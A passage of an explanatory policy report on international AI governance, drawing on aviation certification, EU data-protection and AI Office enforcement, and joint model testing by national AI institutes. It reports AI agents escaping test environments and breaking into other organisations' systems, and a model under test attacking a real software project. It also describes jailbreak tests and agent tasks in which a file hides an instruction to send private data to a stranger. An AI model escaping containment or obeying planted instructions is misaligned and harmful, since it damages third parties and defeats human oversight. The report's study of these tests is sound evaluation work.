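The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their flights to the United States but not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Travel Weekly's *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating* predicted that the downgrade would affect Aeromexico and Volaris most, but would also have a substantial effect on Delta, because Delta owned 49 per cent of Aeromexico. The United States was thus willing to hurt one of its own companies. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

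A downgrade has much less effect when there is little traffic to restrict. When the FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, no Thai airline was flying to the United States. Business Traveller's *FAA downgrades Thailand's safety rating* (2015) explained that the greater worry was that European authorities might follow, but less than a month after the downgrade they decided not to ban any Thai airline. The FAA also downgraded a great power, Russia, in April 2022, but noted that by then no airline was operating regular flights between Russia and the United States.

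### Grounding the 737 MAX

Under mutual recognition, one regulator examines a new aircraft thoroughly and the others mostly accept the result, which saves work but also spreads the first regulator's mistakes.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward than on earlier 737s, and had added software called MCAS to correct their effect on the aircraft's handling. A false reading from one sensor could make MCAS push the nose down. Foreign authorities reviewed parts of the design but largely relied on the FAA, which had left much of the work to Boeing employees. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had pushed the nose down more than two dozen times, according to ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max*. The aircraft stayed in service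 around the world. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157.

This time other countries did not wait for the FAA:

- **11 March:** China became the first country to ban the aircraft.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed, but American officials said there was "no basis" for grounding the aircraft, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia were breaking with convention, because the FAA had for decades defined which aircraft were airworthy.
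- **13 March:** New Zealand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates joined them. Canada then grounded the aircraft, citing new satellite data on the flight path, and the United States did so a few hours later.

The FAA had the best access to Boeing but acted last. The other regulators knew less, but they had seen two similar crashes in five months and could protect their passengers without American consent. They had trusted the FAA too much in 2017, but their right to withdraw that trust limited the damage.

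In the following months the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, to review how it had certified the 737 MAX. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. Foreign authorities also relied less on the FAA's judgment. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but Canada and the European Union waited until January 2021, after their own reviews and test flights. They also allowed pilots to silence a false alarm using a procedure that the FAA had not adopted.

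Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the Boeing 737 MAX until January 2023, during a long trade dispute with the United States. Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns. If China and the United States could each refuse the other's AI models on safety grounds, every refusal would raise the same doubt.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expect agreements on military AI to take much longer. An invented country, Marenia, can illustrate how certification would work. It has one frontier developer, two large data centres and a regulator with a dozen staff.

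The organisation would first set a minimum standard for national regulation. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, Marenia would have to license companies that train models with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the development of each such model, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The FLOP threshold was an example from 2023, to be revised as training became more efficient. Developers would have to describe each planned model to the regulator before creating it, and data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

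Auditors would then visit Marenia. Suppose they find that its parliament has passed the required law, but the regulator has never inspected a data centre and employs nobody who can evaluate a model. Marenia would fail, because the audit covers the capacity to enforce the law as well as the text of the law. The auditors would not inspect the developer, because Trager and colleagues want its technical secrets to stay with the national regulator. The audit therefore depends on the regulator's honesty, as does the advisory service that Stewart suggests.

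Without a certificate for Marenia, certified countries would ban Marenian AI and any goods that rely on it, and would stop selling advanced chips to Marenia. A Marenian maker of ultrasound scanners, for example, would lose its customers in those countries if its scanners used the Marenian model. The government could hire inspectors or ask the international organisation to monitor the developer on its behalf, a service meant for countries that cannot afford a capable regulator. Marenia would still have to impose any penalties itself. Trade could resume once Marenia passed a second audit.

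Governments normally have to organise to enforce sanctions, which often fail because each country hopes that the others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans part of the standard, so that a country that kept buying from Marenia would lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules.

Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, and mention how quickly the Chicago negotiators worked. Those negotiators reached agreement in a month, but the agreement did not include audits of every member, which came half a century later. *International AI Institutions* adds that proposals modelled on older organisations may underestimate how far governments have since moved away from creating new ones.

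### Refusing a great power

If the organisation audited the United States and found its regulation inadequate, every member would have to stop buying American AI and stop selling chips to American companies. Any member that refused would lose its own certificate, and the rest would have to cut off trade with it too. Many governments would rather leave the scheme than give up American models. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement. The rule that makes enforcement against Marenia automatic would therefore make it very dangerous to fail the United States or China, and put auditors under great pressure to pass them.

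Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, so that these countries will join. The board might not help, because it would then include the governments whose regulators most need scrutiny. Trager and colleagues also observe that the great powers shared an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that their interests in AI diverge more.

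The grounding of the 737 MAX shows that American allies will sometimes overrule an American regulator. However, they grounded only one type of aircraft, with fewer than 400 in service, and airlines could fly others instead. AI regulators could similarly refuse a single model while their countries kept using others from the same developer. They would need the legal power to forbid its use and test results that they could compare with one another's, but they would not need an international organisation to give a great power a failing grade.

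Members could also soften the penalty for a whole country, as Category 2 does, by leaving Marenia's existing models on sale and refusing only new ones. Customers would have time to switch, and the cost to the developer would grow as its old models fell behind.

### Would trade law allow the ban?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to treat one country's products worse than another's. The rules include exceptions for measures that protect life and health and for essential security interests, and Trager and colleagues think the ban would probably qualify if it reduced the risks from AI. To decide whether the ban was necessary, a WTO panel would weigh the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and the amount of trade lost. The panel would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

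Marenia could argue that one was, because an importing country could test the Marenian model and admit it if it passed, whatever the state of Marenia's regulator. The importing country could reply that tests miss some dangers, and that only a local regulator can check how the developer trained the model and protects its weights. This reply is reasonable for a frontier model but weak for the software in an ultrasound scanner. It is also debatable whether the exceptions cover how a company makes a product as well as the product itself.

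Exempting powerful countries would weaken the legal case for a ban. In a dispute brought by Antigua, WTO judges accepted in 2005 that the United States could restrict online gambling from abroad to protect public morals. The United States still lost because its law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A group that banned Marenian AI but overlooked an equally weak regulator in a larger country would face the same objection.

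The security exception gives governments more discretion, because it covers action that a state "considers necessary", although WTO panels have claimed the power to review such decisions. WTO enforcement is also weak. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the quorum it needs to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing. Trade law is therefore a smaller obstacle to the ban than governments' reluctance to impose it.

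### Software at the border

Officials can ground an airliner because it has to land somewhere, but AI crosses borders in several forms, some of which officials may never see.

Certified countries can most easily stop a model that the developer runs on its own servers and sells over the internet. They can forbid their companies from buying access and order payment firms and app stores to drop the developer. Some individuals will disguise their location to get around the ban, but hospitals and banks are unlikely to.

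Products that contain AI are harder to control, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a scanner which model analyses its images. Trager and colleagues describe a similar problem in the timber trade, where auditors track certified wood from the forest to the shop because nobody can recognise it by sight. Countries could likewise require importers of AI products to document which models their suppliers used, and digital marks can help show where a file came from. Companies with a reputation to protect would mostly comply, but a less scrupulous one could take a Marenian model, train it a little further and sell it under another name.

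The ban cannot keep out weights that the Marenian developer has published, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The ban would still discourage businesses from using the model openly. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls will have to evolve.

The ban on chip exports is more promising because a developer needs many chips before it has a dangerous model to publish. It resembles Belfield's chip agreement and would also work poorly against countries that control part of the supply chain.

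### Recognising one another's AI rules

Recent work on mutual recognition for AI is partly about saving companies the cost of following many different rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite collections of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and over 200 American laws and regulations. They report that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. They recommend "regulatory interoperability", a deliberate overlap between countries' rules, for example when several governments write the same technical standard into law. Their plan for standard-setting bodies would use certification to connect the systems.

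Some of the institutions needed for this already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national accreditation body, which checks the firms that issue certificates, belongs to an international recognition arrangement. Other criteria include cooperation agreements on AI and action against foreign AI providers. A country can meet the accreditation criterion without having certified an AI model, because the same arrangements cover laboratories that test food or steel. Even a certificate specific to AI may reveal little about a model's dangers. For instance, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company can meet it without showing what a particular model can do.

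Aviation regulators can recognise one another's approvals because they share a detailed minimum standard and can check it against decades of accident reports, neither of which AI regulators have. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites ICAO and its maritime counterpart as bodies that combine standards, audits and incident investigation, but warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

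Certification would also leave out part of each country's AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws across the countries it covers exempt defence and national security. It leaves these fields out of its own comparison because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. The scheme of Trager and colleagues also excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Marenia could therefore hold a valid certificate for its civilian regulator while its army trained a more dangerous model that no auditor would examine.

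## The European Union: national regulators and a central AI Office

The European Union can pass laws by majority vote that bind even the countries that voted against them, and these laws can apply to companies without further legislation by national parliaments. Neither the Basel Committee nor the aviation organisation can do this. The Union has used this power to set up two systems for regulating digital companies. National regulators do most of the enforcement of data protection law, with a procedure for settling their disagreements, while the AI Office in Brussels has sole responsibility for overseeing the most capable AI models. The two systems cover many of the same companies, which makes for an unusually close comparison, though both operate inside a union that is already partly federal.

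### A complaint about Facebook

The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, limits what organisations may do with information about people. It allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. A company that operates across the Union deals mainly with one "lead" authority, in the country where it has its European headquarters.

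On the day the regulation took effect, campaigners complained to the Austrian authority that Facebook made people accept targeted advertising as a condition of using it. Facebook had its European headquarters in Dublin, so the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In October 2021 the Irish authority sent the other national authorities a draft decision. The Irish authority proposed to fine Facebook between €28 million and €36 million for not telling users clearly how it used their data, but accepted that a contract with users could justify the advertising.

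The other authorities had four weeks to object, and several did. Ireland did not accept their objections, so the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, where each member country's authority has a vote. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if two months pass without a decision. In December 2022 it rejected the contract argument and told Ireland to impose a much higher fine. Ireland fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €210 million, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

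Meta then changed its legal justification and continued the advertising. In July 2023 the Norwegian authority used an emergency power that lets any authority act alone, on its own territory, for up to three months. It banned the advertising unless users consented and fined Meta a million kroner (about €90,000) for each day it did not comply. It also asked the board to extend the ban to everywhere the regulation applies, and the board did so in October. Norway is not a member of the Union, but it takes part in the system without a vote on the board.

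### The dependence on Ireland

By the end of 2023 the board had settled nine disputes over draft decisions, and eight of those drafts came from the Irish authority. Authorities had closed hundreds of other cross-border cases without a vote. Most of the disputes involved Ireland because Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters there. Ireland also gains jobs and tax from these companies, so its neighbours suspected it of regulating them leniently. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, claimed that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still undecided. The Irish authority rejected that figure.

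By 2025 the Irish authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines, far more than any other authority, though most of the money was unpaid while companies appealed. That record seems at odds with the suspicion, but the board was responsible for much of the total. Ireland had planned to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million. In a case about sending Europeans' data to the United States, Ireland had proposed no fine. The board insisted on one, and in May 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

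Objections from other regulators changed the outcome because a majority could overrule the lead authority. Under the Basel Committee's peer review, Ireland could have kept its draft, just as the European Union kept its exemption for derivatives. When the board told the Irish authority to open a wider investigation into Meta, the authority sued, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the board.

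The procedure was still slow, largely because the regulation set deadlines for objections and votes but none for the investigation. A reform adopted in late 2025 gives the lead authority fifteen months to produce a draft decision, with up to twelve more for complex cases. It also requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues early, so that other authorities can disagree before it has spent years on a draft. The new rules apply only from April 2027, almost nine years after the Facebook complaint. Even under these deadlines, investigating an AI model could take over two years, and its developer may have replaced it by then.

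### Italy and ChatGPT

National authorities can move much faster when a company has no European headquarters, because they have no lead authority to wait for. OpenAI had no European headquarters on 30 March 2023, when the Italian authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data for training.

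No other authority in the Union ordered a ban, although all apply the same law. The board set up a task force to share information, and it reported more than a year later. In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator became the lead authority. The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million that December for its earlier conduct, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

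Italy got concessions from OpenAI within a month, but it could order changes only for people in Italy. The lead-regulator system would have produced one decision for the whole Union, but much later, and from a regulator that OpenAI had in effect chosen by deciding where in the Union to base itself. A network of AI regulators would face the same choice between fast national action and a slower decision that applies everywhere. It could make this tradeoff less severe by copying the emergency power that Norway used, which lets one country act at once and then requires the others to decide whether to follow.

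### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, mostly governs particular uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants. National authorities police most of these uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

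Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model, with its own staff or with outside experts;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the article reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 93*;
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

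A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could therefore face a fine of $1.5 billion. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing information or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", so a company gains little by hiding evidence of a worse breach. The Commission does not license models. The developer does the required testing before release, and the Commission can intervene if it finds the testing inadequate.

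An amendment adopted in June 2026, set out in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. National authorities continue to supervise systems in some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. For the systems it supervises, the office may enter a company's premises in the Union, copy its records and question its staff. If the company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A national judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is needed. Only the Union's Court of Justice can review whether the office's decision is lawful.

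This is close to the direct authority that Hamilton wanted, and it takes a good deal of power away from national regulators. If the Austrian authority suspects that ChatGPT breaks the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office must say within four months whether it will, and Austria has no vote to overrule a refusal.

National regulators can still supply the Commission with evidence. In October 2025, a Dutch privacy investigation into chatbots' election advice appeared to reveal breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The findings went to the Commission.

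### Why legislators centralised

Legislators put general-purpose models under central supervision to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise", according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. Where a company builds a system on its own model, they wanted to avoid overlapping powers, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161*. The government chairing the negotiations argued in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) that new rules for general-purpose models would need a more centralised system, while national supervision of other AI already worked well. It also predicted that the AI Office would become "an international reference point", because no other body in the world could enforce rules on such models.

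Ireland's record is an obvious argument for the choice, although none of these texts blames Ireland. If the AI Act had copied the lead system, Ireland would probably have supervised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and France would have supervised Mistral, its own leading developer. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were still arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A national regulator might have struggled to be strict with a company its government was protecting.

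Expertise is the stronger of the official reasons. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and 27 countries would have had to compete for them. The Commission has not yet hired many either. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe before the enforcement powers began, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission also plans to buy in more capacity for evaluations, especially in cybersecurity, but aims to have it working only by 2027.

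The national part of the system has had a worse start. The June amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Legislators said the technical standards were late and countries were late in setting up their authorities. Only the second delay is a failing of the decentralised design.

Centralisation does not make a regulator independent. The law requires data protection authorities to be independent of their governments. The AI Office, however, is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European AI. Fortune (2026) describes the office's enforcement team as part of a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. A company or foreign government that wants leniency can now direct its pressure at a single institution.

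### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The office's first large case arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, two days before it gained the power to compel answers, the Commission said it was talking to both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

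*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the first such requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether a model could break out of the environment it ran in. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the Union.

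On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, they could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had not accused anyone of a breach. It was still moving faster than regulators had in the Irish cases, but the long delays in those cases came at a later stage.

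### Does the Act cover a test?

The investigations may fail because of an exemption. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, which includes using it in its own business. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's case therefore probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents. The duty applies to models already on the market, but this model was unreleased and the test was internal. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the inquiries, raised the same doubt.

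Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads the exemption more narrowly. In this view, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and uses that system for its own work in the Union, such as writing code. A separate exception for scientific research would protect only systems built purely for science, such as a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study it. Pistillo calls the question open. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of this reading because it excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for purely internal use.

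Even on Pistillo's reading, a test remains exempt if the company has not yet put the model to any use. The case against OpenAI may therefore depend on whether its staff were already working with the model, and where. The Commission could also argue that an agent on the open internet is being tested in real-world conditions, which the exemption excludes. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. Bloomberg's sources mentioned a third possibility, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. That would be easier to argue if a version of the model was already on sale.

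If the sceptics are right, the world's strongest AI regulator has no authority over the first tests of a new model, when nobody yet knows what it can do. The Council's 2023 draft already excluded research before release, so legislators seem to have intended at least part of this gap. They could close it fairly quickly. The June amendment took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert, whereas a treaty would need every party's consent.

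### The court and the budget

The Irish government could not suspend an order from the AI Office to a company based in Dublin, because EU law overrides national law. The Court of Justice established this principle in 1964. If Irish officials refused to help with an inspection, the Commission could take Ireland to that court.

The court can also fine member states that disobey it. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on the treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. The American Congress of the 1780s could not do this, since it depended on the states for money. Deductions would hurt a rich member less, because rich members pay more into the budget than they get back.

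Regulators in Japan, Canada and Britain share no court, budget or supreme law. They could copy the data protection board's procedure, with its draft decisions, deadlines and votes, but a regulator that lost a vote could ignore the result. The Union's members accepted such constraints over several decades, mainly for the sake of trade. They can leave, as Britain did in 2020, before the AI Act existed. British developers must still obey the Act to sell models in the Union.

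### How far market access reaches

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever it trained the model. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the Union, and their copyright policies must comply with EU law even if they did all the training outside the Union. The Union thus binds American and Chinese developers without a treaty or the consent of their governments. It can do so because its market has about 450 million people, most of them well off by world standards.

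Market access works best for requirements that a developer has to meet only once. If the Commission makes a developer test a model for help with biological weapons, the results are just as useful in Brazil, and the developer is unlikely to build a less secure version for everyone else. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". The effect is weaker when a company can easily treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the Union, and Apple delayed its AI features there by several months. This may have made Europeans safer, but it did not change the products elsewhere.

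The Union also wants access to the models it threatens to ban, which makes the threat less convincing. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, The Next Web reports, before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. In the speech announcing the plans for evaluations, Virkkunen said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans must be able to use them. The American government can also retaliate against enforcement. Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Union fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

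The EU has little leverage over companies that do no business in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, a total of more than €90 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Union and that EU law did not apply to it. A non-European AI developer that kept its best model for its own use, or sold it only in its home country, could make the same argument. The AI Office's inspectors may enter premises in the Union, but most of the data centres that train frontier models are elsewhere.

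A recall would not work on published weights, and neither would the import ban on Marenia. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said it did not operate in Italy. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

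## National AI institutes and their joint tests

The EU's AI Office also belongs to a much looser body, a network of ten government institutes and offices that test advanced AI models. The network is the closest existing equivalent to a group of national AI regulators that test models together and share what they learn, but most of the other members cannot give orders to developers and are more like laboratories than regulators.

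### Ten members and a new name

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI institutes in November 2023. On 21 November 2024, they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and it does not set up a secretariat, common budget or voting procedure.

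Each member therefore pays for its own work, and some can afford far more than others. Britain gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million in 2023, while Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly recorded computing power of its own (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Australia used outside researchers for the second joint test, including the national science agency's data group and a university institute (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

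China has never been a member of the network. Chinese research organisations set up their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The United States remains a member but has become less active. It did not take part in the third joint test, although its standards agency, NIST, has since published the network's agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

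In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The network's new name accurately describes a narrower job, in which the institutes measure what models can do and leave governments to decide how to respond.

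### Three teams, one model

The first joint test, in October and November 2024, was a trial of the method. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, and met weekly to compare their work. All three used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and showed the model eight worked examples before each question. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 92 per cent, the result would have depended on which country ran the test.

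The teams exchanged code and logs and found the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs picked out the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

Their results differed more on a second test, of reading comprehension, because the teams had instructed the model differently, not because of a bug. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions. Each score was correct for the procedure used. Similarly, in a test of dangerous abilities, the team that tries hardest will find the most danger, so a low score from a less persistent team is poor evidence that a model is safe.

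### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, published in February 2025. It tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy and intellectual property, and included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Singapore ran them on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its judgments.

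*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human checkers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks, though on privacy the English answers were worse than those in some other languages. The automated judge disagreed with the human checkers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Often the model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

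A prompt can be translated perfectly and still test the wrong thing. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian checkers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer improper there. The poem is protected in Britain until the end of 2035, so regulators in the two countries could agree on what the model wrote and still disagree on whether the response was improper.

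In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, Britain ran 13,000 prompts from a French test ten times each. The members had agreed on common software and instructions beforehand, so they had much less to reconcile afterward than in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warns in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) against taking the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release.

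### Agents with tools

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, models that can use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal requests, while others were innocent requests that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

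*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. In the earlier exercise, the best results for single categories reached about 99 per cent. The agents' pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. The two automated judges disagreed with human checkers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

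In the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the AI Office gave two other models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process produced almost no additional successes. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's, although the full report and the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* differ on which model.

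Faults in the test mattered more. One puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real name was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The institutes searched the logs of the easier puzzle set for signs of technical faults and found them in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around many of these faults, but a regulator who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that a model was harmless when the test was broken. Chance was another problem, because each model solved about half of the easier puzzles inconsistently, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others.

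### Who ran the models

Separate institutes guard against a shared mistake only if more than one of them runs the test. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia also ran tests in the second and third exercises, Japan in the second, and France, South Korea and the AI Office in the third. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

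In the third exercise, Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which brought local dangers into the test. But Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada had a similar role, so national poverty does not explain the pattern, and the records do not show whether either country wanted to do more. An institute that only writes tasks or checks translations has to rely on others' accounts of how the model was run. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work.

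As of November 2026, no joint exercise published after July 2025 had been found. The institutes' network has concentrated on guidance instead. In February 2026 it set out eight points of agreement, described in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should report how uncertain their results are and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. Members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

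The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These are the tests a regulator would most need for a frontier model. The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, which was among the network's original aims. Members plan to work on agents next.

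### What makes a result usable abroad

Suppose the British institute tells Canada's that a new model can break into hospital networks. Canada would first need to know whether Britain had tested the version Canadians would use, with the same safeguards, and how the testers had prompted it. Under the guidance from the institutes' network, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may need different instructions to get the best out of different models. Identical instructions make a comparison neater but can hide what one of the models can do.

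The result must also arrive in time. Every model that the network has named in its joint tests already had weights that anyone could download. This made the exercises easy to organise, but they did not test how institutes would share an unreleased model that its developer wants to keep secret.

Secrecy creates a further difficulty, because institutes can repeat one another's tests only if they have seen the contents. Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold, for instance, questions about biological weapons and successful jailbreaks. If evaluators published such material, developers might train on it, deliberately or not, which would make later scores meaningless. Institutes could exchange it privately if each trusted the others to protect it. They would also have to trust one another to contain the models. This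 trust matters because in July 2026 a model under test at the British institute attacked a real software project.

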